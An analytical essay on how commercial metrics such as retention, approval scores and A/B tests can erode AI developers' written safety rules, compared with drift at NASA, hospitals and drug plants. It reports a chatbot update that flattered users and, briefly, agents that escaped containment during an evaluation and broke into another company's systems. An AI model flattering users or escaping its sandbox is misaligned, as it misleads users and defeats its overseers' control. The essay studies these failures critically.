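# How commercial metrics erode written safety policies inside AI developers

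## The written rules and the commercial numbers

Companies that build large AI models write rules for how a model should answer people, which abilities would make it too dangerous to release, and what checks it must pass before release. They also track commercial numbers, such as how many people use the product each day, how many come back and how much they pay. In this setting, policy erosion means that the pursuit of these numbers weakens the rules. Models or staff can stop doing what a rule requires while its text stays the same, or someone can edit the rule so that it requires less. The companies whose conduct is most relevant here are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Meta and xAI (Grok).

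### The documents

A behaviour specification is a developer's written account of how its models should respond. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Both companies publish them, whereas Meta wrote its content risk standards for internal use. These documents mainly bind the model, which the company trains to follow them, but some also contain promises about the company's own conduct.

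A safety framework is a public document on catastrophic risk in which a developer states which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. The developer both writes the framework and is bound by it. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as the companion to the Model Spec, with the framework covering dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for, and the Spec covering model behavior in ordinary situations.

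Usage policies are also public, and they bind customers. OpenAI's set out how people may use ChatGPT and the API, which outside developers use to build its models into their own products. Customers who break these policies risk action against their accounts.

Launch procedures are the steps that staff must complete before a new version reaches users. Outsiders rarely see them. OpenAI outlined its own in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), but only after withdrawing a faulty update. Launch procedures are probably the written rules that commercial numbers can influence most easily, because staff present those numbers at launch meetings.

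### How the Model Spec works

OpenAI released a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) divided the contents into objectives, rules and default behaviours, which OpenAI meant as guidelines for the researchers and trainers whose feedback steers the model. The company has revised the text at least six times since. The latest revision, of October 29, 2026, arranges the guidance around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the company's red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same.

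That ranking is the core of the document. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 2025, every instruction carries a level of authority, and a higher level beats a lower one:

- Root rules sit at the top and nobody can override them in a conversation, including OpenAI. The ban on sexual content involving minors is one.
- System rules also come from OpenAI, but the company can vary them by product or by the user's age.
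- Developer instructions come from businesses that build on the API. A shop, for instance, may tell the model to steer customers toward its own goods.
- User instructions come from whoever is typing.
- Guidelines give way even to a hint. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI calls root and system rules "hard rules" and calls behaviour that users or developers can change "defaults". Some defaults are easier to change than others. Tone can shift with the conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, because, as OpenAI puts it, they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The company prefers to place as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, so it intends much of the Spec to be easy to override. If OpenAI moved a rule from root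 to user level, it would therefore change what it promises, even if the wording stayed the same.

One root rule deals with commercial motives directly. OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" on September 12, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in an update concerned mostly with models that take actions on a user's behalf. Under it the model may pursue only the goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec. Among the goals it must not adopt, OpenAI lists "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". The worked example is a user on the free plan who is short of money and wonders about upgrading. A compliant answer compares the plans and points out that the free one may well be enough. An answer that urges the user to upgrade is a violation. (The shop's sales assistant is in the clear, since the rule covers the revenue of AI providers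 and the shop is a customer.)

The October 2025 version of that section does not mention time spent. The March 2026 post does, describing "No other objectives" as a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit "and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The root rule governs what the model may try to achieve, whereas the post describes OpenAI's own intentions in training. A model could follow the root rule perfectly and still be the version that OpenAI picked because people used it more. Only the post's broader commitment would count against that choice, and because it excludes only "non-beneficial" time, someone has to judge which time benefited the user, which a measure of time spent cannot show.

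Other parts of the Spec clearly reduce engagement if the model follows them. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", against language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. If a lonely user follows a suggestion to call a friend, that counts as a lost session by some measures.

### What the numbers measure

A commercial metric is a number that a company tracks as an indicator of business success. The usual ones are daily active users, retention, time spent and revenue. Thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences are less directly commercial. They record approval, which a developer has reason to want both as a sign of quality and because satisfied people tend to stay.

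| Metric | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | Distinct people who use the product on a given day | Why they came and whether it helped; one question counts the same as six hours |
| Retention | Share of a starting group still using the product after a set period, such as 30 days | The difference between a useful habit and dependence; a person who solved the problem and left counts as a loss |
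| Time spent | Minutes of use per person or per session | Whether the minutes were worth anything; a quicker answer can lower the figure |
| Thumbs-up rate | Share of rated responses that users marked as good | Everyone who pressed neither button, and errors the user could not spot |
| Side-by-side preference | How often people choose one of two responses to the same prompt | Whether either response was any good, and what happened once the user acted on it |
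| Revenue | Money from subscriptions, API use and other sales | Harm to people who pay nothing, and harm that shows up after the payment |

These are all reasonable metrics. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a product nobody returns to is probably not helping many people. The problems are all in the right-hand column, which includes much of the Spec's subject matter: honesty, dependence, and effects on people outside the conversation.

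### One update, from training to launch

In May 2025, OpenAI described how it updates the models in ChatGPT. It starts with a base model, already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tunes it on good answers written by people or existing models. Then it uses reinforcement learning. The model responds to a prompt, OpenAI scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. With these scores, called reward signals, OpenAI tries to capture qualities including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The signals OpenAI chooses and the weight it gives each one shape the resulting model.

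A commercial metric can first compete with a written rule when a developer combines the signals used to score a model's answers. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one signal measures agreement with the Spec and the other measures user approval. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the Spec and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on the Spec and 0.2 on approval, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever the weight on the Spec is below 0.625. Nobody has changed the text of the Spec, and the engineer who changed the weights may have done so for an unrelated reason.

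The cause of a model's behavior is harder to identify in real cases. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser-style phrasing such as "You'll never believe…", according to its release notes. Such phrases invite another message, so a reward signal based on usage or approval could plausibly have encouraged them. But OpenAI didn't give a cause, and the habit may have come from another source, such as the text the model was trained on.

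OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one candidate model. It runs the candidate through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. If no test corresponds to a written rule, the people deciding on the launch have no score for that rule to weigh against the others. OpenAI narrowed this gap in March 2026 by releasing Model Spec Evals, a test suite meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, but notes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies.

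Internal experts also talk to the candidate model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They know the Spec well, so they can catch a breach that no test covers. But their findings are judgments, which are easy to discount when compared with a percentage.

Safety evaluations have more force because a failure can block the launch. As of May 2025, the blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track overall progress than to block a release. For potentially frontier models, the company also checks for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and the safety framework applies at this stage.

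The next step is an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between large enough groups most likely comes from the model. The test covers only what the company records during the days it runs, so it could easily miss an effect that takes months to build, such as growing reliance on the model. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", a term it does not define. Its account does not mention daily users, retention or revenue. OpenAI has therefore documented that approval figures inform its launches, but not whether strictly commercial figures do.

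The people who decide whether to launch a model have to weigh both the written rules and the commercial numbers, which may conflict. Some expert testers felt that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but the A/B test looked good, so OpenAI relied on the test and launched the update. It later promised to let behavioural problems block a launch.

Data from monitoring after release can protect a rule as well as weaken it. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model that was intended to improve the length of responses. It did so less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

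### Drift, relaxation and rivals

Practice drift occurs when the behavior of people or models moves away from a written rule while the text stays the same. In the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI shipped a model that flattered its users even though the company's own Spec discouraged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of truth or their interests.

A gap between the written rules and a model's behavior shows drift only if earlier models followed the rules more closely. OpenAI aims to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and it acknowledges that training can lag behind the text, miss unusual cases or teach the wrong lesson by accident. On the day it published the October 2026 Spec, it also released an update to make GPT-6 flatter Free and Go users less, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy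 of the company's notices. The update could have been correcting drift, or it could have been moving the model toward a standard it had never met.

Policy relaxation means rewriting a rule so that it demands less. A possible case is OpenAI's rule that a model should keep side effects, such as deleting files or spending money, proportionate, disclosed, and reversible where possible. In October 2026, OpenAI moved this rule from root level to user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regretted the move, but also reported an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no functional difference given what users could already authorize. The new text also keeps a root-level instruction to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise. The move looks like a formal relaxation that may have changed little in practice, and there is no evidence that any metric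 prompted it.

When a model's behaviour drifts from the written rules, the developer can end up relaxing the rules. OpenAI treats behaviour from training that contradicts the Spec as a serious bug and works "either to adjust behavior or the Model Spec". Changing the text is sometimes right, because the rule was bad. But the same procedure would allow OpenAI to adopt a model's habit as the official standard after users have come to like it.

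Competitive pressure, the fear of losing ground to rivals, is a separate influence, and it needs no metric at all. Some OpenAI models reason in a hidden text before they answer, and OpenAI shows users at most a summary. In the October 2025 Spec it gives two reasons: the reasoning may contain content that breaks the rules, and there are "competitive reasons". No usage figure comes into that. Compare January 2026, when OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 because, in the words of the release notes, "users prefer faster responses". There a measured preference drove the decision, and OpenAI mentioned no rival. (It concerned a product setting, so no written rule gave way in either case.)

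Pressure from metrics and pressure from competitors often occur together, as when daily users fall because a competitor has released something better. Identifying which one weakened a safety policy still matters because the remedies differ. Taking usage figures out of launch meetings would somewhat reduce the pressure from metrics, but it would do very little about a competitor's release date.

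## Gradual relaxation of safety rules in hospitals, drug plants and engineering firms

AI developers have had written safety rules for only a few years, too short a time to see how such rules hold up. Hospitals, drug plants and engineering firms have had theirs for decades, and researchers have watched people in all three give up rules they once accepted. Few of these studies involve a metric like daily active users, and the pressure comes mostly from cost, workload and schedules. They can therefore show how people abandon a rule under pressure, but not that a commercial metric has the same effect.

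### The Challenger O-rings

The classic case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Its booster rockets were stacks of steel segments, and each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to keep the burning gas inside. Neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how both came to accept this contact.

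In 1977 a test showed that the shuttle's booster joints opened slightly under pressure, although the design assumed they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent. The commission found no reply to either. In 1980 NASA classed the joint as "1R". The 1 meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle, and the R stood for redundant, because the joint had a backup ring. But according to the same entry, nobody knew whether the backup would seal once pressure passed 40 percent of the expected maximum.

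The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, eroded a primary O-ring in a booster joint to a depth of 0.053 inch. No one raised the damage at NASA's top-level review before the next flight. A year later Marshall accepted that the backup ring was unreliable and removed the R, for "redundant", from the joint's criticality rating. NASA required a fail-safe for such parts, so the programme needed a waiver to keep flying. Headquarters approved one on March 28, 1983, days before the next launch. Two managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but L. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection.

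After two more primary rings eroded on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol relied on a calculation that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed. Because of that 0.005-inch margin, erosion came to be expected, and Marshall concluded in its problem report that it was "not a constraint to future launches". The damage also became more common, partly because of a safety check. To test the seals, technicians pumped air into the joints, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure at the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent.

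On a shuttle flight in April 1985, a primary O-ring at the nozzle eroded by 0.171 inch, almost twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. The backup ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, imposed a launch constraint in response, which is supposed to hold up flights until NASA has solved a problem or has good enough reason to think it won't recur. According to the Presidential Commission, he then regularly waived the constraint, including for Challenger's flight. Before that launch, Thiokol engineers advised against flying below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The temperature at the joints was 31°F.

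In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from a safety rule as normal because no disaster has followed. Each anomaly led to an analysis that widened the limit, and the next safe landing seemed to confirm the analysis. By the eve of the launch, engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, whereas earlier they would have had to show that it was safe.

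Vaughan argued that managers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe, because years of paperwork had given them reasons to believe it. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Most of the steps were procedures (a reclassification, a waiver, a constraint), and staff largely followed them. The commission was harsher, finding that NASA had minimized the joint problems in management briefings. The 1983 waiver fits either reading, since a manager with a launch a week away can also honestly believe that the joint is safe.

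Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, explains why nobody higher up intervened. When specialists divide the work and pass summaries up a hierarchy, warnings get lost even if nobody hides them. In February 1985 the top-level review heard only that the erosion was acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy", more than two years after Marshall had stopped classifying the joint as redundant. Senior NASA managers apparently never learned of the launch constraint, although the agency's rules required Marshall to report it. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told investigators that he would have insisted on a redesign in 1982 if he had known. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, described five communication or organisational failures behind the launch decision, and the Presidential Commission tied four of them to faults in the safety programme, including poor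 trend analysis.

### Drift without an anomaly

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. People vary their methods a little from day to day and discover which ones take less effort, while managers make it clear which ones cost less. Both pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and toward the third, so practices can drift even without a run of lucky escapes.

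Workers may get no warning that they are close to an accident. Hazardous systems have several layers of defence, so if somebody skips one check, the others usually prevent an accident and nobody notices a problem. How close one person is to an accident therefore depends on which checks other people have skipped. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the operation had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see the combined effect on the ship's stability. He thought removing the immediate cause of such an accident would achieve little, because another cause would very likely lead to one later.

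Rasmussen was sceptical of most remedies. If engineers add a safety margin, people adapt and use it up. A safety campaign works only while it continues, because the opposing pressure never stops. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. He also denied that a broken rule is itself a sign of danger. Workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, and civil servants strike by working exactly to rule.

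Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) added a third account, which he called practical drift. In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Planners had written common procedures for all the units, but each unit adapted them to its own daily work. The helicopter crews, for example, were using a different identification code from the one the fighter pilots expected in that area. When units rarely depend on each other, such mismatches do no harm until one unit has to rely on another having followed the original rule, at which point they become fatal.

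These accounts lead to different expectations. If Vaughan is right, limits should move after an anomaly that ended well, and the people who moved them should have recorded honest justifications. On Rasmussen's model, practice should move toward whatever is cheaper and easier even when nothing unusual has happened, and start moving again once a safety campaign ends. Snook's account is a reason to look for trouble between teams that each have a good record. At an AI developer, those could be the team that writes the behaviour specification, the team that sets the reward signals and the team that reads the A/B tests.

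### Rules that hospital staff stopped following

*The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes cases in which whole groups of staff ignored rules they knew well. One neonatal unit kept its drugs in a locked electronic cart. If a nurse drew less than a full vial, a second nurse had to watch her throw the rest away and enter a password to confirm it. The nurses were busy, disliked interrupting each other, and resented the suggestion that they might steal drugs, so they shared their passwords and each confirmed her own disposals with a colleague's password.

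Other violations were meant to help the patient. A phlebotomist tore the fingertip off her glove before drawing blood from newborns, to feel the vein better and avoid sticking the baby twice. She stopped only after three confrontations with her supervisor. In a much worse case, an anesthesiologist switched off a ventilator for an x-ray and failed to restart it. No alarm sounded because someone had silenced the alarms indefinitely, possibly to stop the constant beeping. The patient never recovered and later died. Banja, quoted in *Shortcuts and normalization of deviance* (2010), cited a study of a more routine violation, in which about 17 percent of anesthesiologists removed blood pressure or ECG cables before the patient had woken up.

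Banja gave seven reasons why hospital safety rules lapse. Staff find a rule inefficient, don't know about it or don't understand it, struggle with new technology, think that breaking it helps the patient, or believe that it is meant for less trustworthy people. Colleagues are afraid to speak up, and supervisors soften bad news before passing it on. The example closest to a commercial motive is a hospital whose only neurosurgeon behaves badly. Administrators may leave him alone because, if he left, the hospital would lose his operations and the referrals that come with them. They regard that loss as a disaster and think harm to a patient is improbable.

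New staff notice loose practices that their colleagues no longer see, but they usually soon get used to them too. In hospital interviews for *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, one participant described a clinician who at first found the local process for obtaining blood for transfusion looser than elsewhere. After a while, the clinician said, you "just accept" that this is how things work.

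Researchers at a French military teaching hospital measured how fast this kind of drift happens. In 2004 the chief anaesthetist asked colleagues to write down, the day before an operation, which drugs they planned to use and how they would maintain the anaesthesia and keep the airway open. Everyone signed the rule, and hardly anyone knew that two colleagues were checking the files. Before the rule, doctors recorded 62 percent of the required items on average, because many already did so out of habit. In the first two weeks the figure rose to 78 percent. It held up reasonably well at six months but had fallen sharply by twelve months, and for some items it was almost back to where it began.

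Compliance was worse for unscheduled operations, and by the end of the year also for Monday operations, which a single anaesthetist had to prepare on Sunday. One respected senior doctor stopped complying, and others probably followed that example. Nobody had raised the rule in official briefings during the year, and none of the recorded complications were related to breaking it. This was one ward with a handful of doctors, so the exact timing may not generalise. The pattern is still close to Rasmussen's, since compliance failed first where time was short and staff had no bad outcomes to warn them.

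A 2006 paper extending Rasmussen's model to health care concluded that violations can be a mark of a very safe system, because people can only break rules that exist, and many violations save time at little risk. It recommended dropping some constraints, strengthening checks by colleagues and restraining the few dangerous individuals. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, likewise treats the view that violations are mostly harmful as one school of thought among others. Relaxing a pointless rule can therefore be a safety measure, because staff who ignore it every day may learn to ignore important rules too.

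### Drug plants between inspections

There is much more data on the drug industry, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the same plants repeatedly. *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used the results of these inspections to track how well plants around the world kept to the routines that maintain product quality over time. It found that decay in these routines was widespread, that plants differed significantly in how much they decayed, and that FDA inspections halted the decay.

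The University of Illinois News Bureau noted that the decay occurred even though these plants are strictly regulated and their customers depend on every batch being the same. Gains in quality tended to fade over time, according to the Carlson School of Management, where Siemsen worked, and an inspection renewed attention to the routines. A takeover could have a similar effect because, as Anand explained in the Illinois release, *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread* (2012), the buyer is usually the healthier company and may bring better quality control.

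The statistical model used the logarithm of the time since the last inspection. On that scale, going from one year to two counts for as much as going from two years to four, so the early months matter most. The size of the decay also depended on how the previous inspection had gone. The original table gave one of the coefficients for this dependence the wrong sign, which reversed the relationship. Anand and colleagues corrected it from −0.037 to 0.037 in a later *Erratum*, and the main findings did not change.

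One weakness of these data is that the FDA doesn't choose plants at random. If it returns sooner to plants with bad records, short gaps between inspections will tend to go with poor results. But that would make decay harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have produced the finding. The most important point for AI is that outside inspectors did the measuring, and they enforced regulations the plant could not rewrite.

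### The case for drift at AI developers

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, made what they believe is the first sustained attempt to apply Vaughan's idea to the leading AI companies. They drew four mechanisms from Challenger, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, then looked for each one in AI. They also cited *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2022), which covered 33 studies and found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. Researchers who set out to apply this concept are likely to find examples of it, so the review can't be used to estimate how common drift is.

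Some of the four mechanisms are better supported than others. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof to whoever urges caution. Barkett and colleagues argue that this shift has already happened at AI companies, but they cite largely theoretical works, including a 2016 model of an AI race and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and do not examine a particular launch. The GPT-4o update would have been better evidence, because OpenAI gave more weight to a favourable A/B test than to the doubts of its own expert testers.

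False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. When a model passes its tests and then causes no visible trouble, people gain confidence in both the model and the tests, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. This is plausible, and it is how the O-ring limits widened. Barkett and colleagues add that in July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But that was a conspicuous failure, and false assurance builds when nothing seems to go wrong. The incident would support their case only if OpenAI went on to treat such escapes as acceptable.

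The main evidence for structural secrecy is that safety researchers have resigned publicly, saying that their companies put products first. One of them, Jan Leike, led alignment work at OpenAI and described himself as an executive there. If someone in that position raised concerns and lost, the warning probably reached people with authority, and they disagreed with it. That looks more like a deliberate choice, the explanation Vaughan rejected for Challenger, than like information failing to reach them.

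Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. AI companies define their own safety policies, run many of the tests and decide what follows from the results. That is a serious weakness, but "erosion" may be the wrong word. The regulator that oversaw Boeing had decades of independence to lose, whereas Barkett and colleagues themselves describe oversight of AI as embryonic.

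Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the resignations and policy revisions fit normalization but also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They propose testing whether policy changes follow new safety information, which would suggest that companies are learning, or competitive events, which would suggest that they are normalizing. They leave this test to future work.

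### Where the analogy breaks down

The nurses who shared passwords broke the drug cart rule because they could not change it, whereas an AI developer can edit its own safety framework or behaviour specification so that its staff comply. Policy relaxation then replaces practice drift, and an inspector who compares conduct with the current text will find nothing wrong. NASA's O-ring case falls between the two, since NASA kept the fail-safe requirement but waived it. The case is a better guide to AI than the hospital cases because the relaxation also left signed documents behind.

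Open editing also raises the question of whether the developer tells readers what it changed, which hospital research had no reason to ask. Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that two theories of organisations predict different answers. If structural secrecy explains the omissions, they should be patchy, because the people who write the change notes list only the changes they know about. If a company is keeping up a formal policy for show while it does something else, it should be less likely to disclose changes that weaken its commitments than changes that strengthen them.

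AI developers also learn about harm differently. The boosters came back after nearly every flight, and engineers could measure the missing rubber in thousandths of an inch. Nobody can measure a user's growing dependence on a chatbot that precisely. It builds up over months in private conversations, and the user may not regard it as harm. But some problems show up faster than they would in a hospital. Automated monitoring caught a rise in content flags within days of OpenAI's o4-mini update in June 2025.

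The larger difference is that a lapse at an AI developer can register as a success. When the anaesthetists skipped their notes, they saved a few minutes, but no hospital metric improved as a result. If a model flatters its users, approval scores and perhaps retention may rise, and the people who decide on the launch will see the improvement. Rasmussen's pressure toward cheaper and easier work came from many small, informal experiences, whereas at an AI developer part of that pressure comes from measured scores. In training, reward signals can move the model away from a rule even if every engineer involved supports the rule, so the erosion doesn't depend on people making excuses.

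AI products can change within weeks, so a good record for one version is weaker evidence about the next than the shuttle's record was. Before the Challenger launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times in almost five years on much the same booster design, so NASA's confidence at least rested on experience with that design. The rules for AI change quickly too. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec about once every five months on average. In the French hospital, compliance still looked respectable after six months. At OpenAI's pace, the text may well change before practice has had time to drift far from it, so anyone looking for erosion has to track both the text and the practice.

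Fast change also has an advantage. To fix the O-ring problem properly, NASA would have had to ground the fleet and redesign the joint, and it did neither. OpenAI only had to go back to the previous version to deal with the o4-mini fault. When a fault is that easy to fix, a developer has much less reason to get used to it, at least if the fault isn't also raising its usage figures.

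## How a measured goal displaces an unmeasured one

Good care and honest answers are hard to measure, so the people who run hospitals and chatbots rely partly on things that are easy to measure, such as waiting times and return visits. Researchers in several fields have described how a measured goal can displace an unmeasured one. They describe different problems, though people often call them all Goodhart's law, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

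### Goodhart's law and its relatives

Goodhart's law is the economist Charles Goodhart's claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control, because people then change their behavior. Bevan and Hood recount in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that his example was the British government's failed attempt to control inflation in the 1980s through money supply targets.

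Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more an organisation bases decisions on a number, the more people will corrupt the number and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell's example was President Nixon's campaign against crime. He thought it mainly affected the crime figures, because police recorded fewer offences and moved others into less serious categories.

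In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the multitask problem, in which rewarding a measured task can draw effort away from an unmeasured one, even if nobody cheats and the measurement is accurate. Suppose a teacher can spend an hour either on exam drill or on getting pupils to think for themselves. On a flat salary she does some of both. If the school starts paying for exam results, every hour away from drill costs her money, so she drills more. Her pupils' scores rise because they have become better at exams. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when two tasks compete for the same effort and only one can be measured, a weak reward for the measured task, or none at all, may work better than a strong one.

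The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler used the word "surrogation" for a mistake in thinking, in which managers lose sight of a goal and act as though its measure were the goal. For example, a shop manager whose company wants loyal customers and measures loyalty with a satisfaction survey may come to think that a high score is the same thing as loyalty. In a 2012 experiment, the researchers found that paying people on a single measure encouraged surrogation, and that paying them on several measures of the same goal reduced it.

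These distinctions affect how an AI developer should respond to a suspect metric. If return visits no longer track usefulness, the developer needs a better measure of usefulness. But if return visits track it well and the team has stopped working on honesty, a better measure of usefulness could make matters worse, because managers will feel safer attaching rewards to it. A team that believes return visits are the same thing as usefulness won't see a problem to fix.

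### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the Department of Health in England published star ratings for the trusts that run public hospitals and ambulances. Each rating combined about 50 measures into one score, but a few key targets got most of the attention. Managers who missed them risked being publicly shamed and fired. Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror" and found large improvements in the reported figures. In 2002, 23 percent of emergency department patients spent more than four hours there. By spring 2004 only 5.3 percent did, although more people were coming in.

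The ratings probably caused much of the change. Ambulance services had been instructed since 1996 to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. After the target began to count toward the stars, even the worst reached nearly 70 percent. Long waits for hospital treatment were also more common in the rest of the United Kingdom, which had the same kind of health service without the stars. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

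In 2004/05, 96 percent of emergency patients were dealt with within four hours according to official records, but only 77 percent of patients in an independent survey recalled being dealt with that quickly. The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier. The service therefore seems to have become faster, but the survey figure rose by roughly 8 percentage points while the official figure rose by about 18.

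Some of the gap came from staff improving the reported figures instead of shortening waits, a fairly pure example of Campbell's law. Investigators found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times, and the records of some showed an unusual spike at exactly eight minutes. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the door until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a limit on time spent waiting for a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and reclassifying them as beds. Auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three.

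The worst outcome Bevan and Hood report came from a major hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and that is probably an undercount. The multitask problem fits this case better than Goodhart's law does, because the figure for new patients was accurate and the harm fell on patients the target didn't cover.

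Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the English Midlands, is the best-known case. In 2013, a public inquiry led by Robert Francis reported that patients there had suffered appalling neglect between 2005 and 2009. Francis partly blamed the board for putting national access targets, balanced books and its bid for the greater independence of "foundation trust" status ahead of acceptable care. A nurse testified that emergency staff regularly falsified waiting times to avoid breaching the four-hour limit. The regulator granted the trust its new status in February 2008, while the neglect was going on. The trust was also cutting costs, and Francis criticised its culture and its overseers too, so nobody can say how much of the harm came from the targets alone.

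Supporters of the targets have a good case too. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, the university where Bevan worked, wrote that there was "no doubt" the approach worked, because it made managers concentrate on waiting times, which fell "sharply and steadily". Long waits are themselves harmful, and the English health service had failed to fix them for decades. Bevan and Hood did not recommend scrapping targets, but they objected that the government never systematically audited the figures. Most of the figures came from the organisations being assessed, so no one knew how much of the improvement was real or what harm the targets had done elsewhere. The star ratings were little help in judging this, since a three-star trust could contain a scandalously poor clinical service, and other researchers found no relationship between the ratings and the quality of adult critical care.

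### Drug-review deadlines

Under agreements with the drug industry that date from 1992, companies pay fees to the FDA, the US drug regulator, and the agency promises to decide on 90 percent of new drug applications within a set time, usually ten months, or six for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Speed is much easier to measure than the care reviewers take over a drug's dose and warnings.

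In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had more safety problems. They counted a drug as having a problem if it left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Of the drugs approved shortly before the deadline, 14 percent had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the others.

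The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published new figures that summer. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports them as 15 percent of 88 drugs and 5 percent of 226. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch". There were only about 13 problem drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so correcting a handful of errors cut the ratio between the groups' rates from nearly 5 to 1 down to 3 to 1. A gap as large as the corrected one would still arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, though chance is not the only alternative explanation.

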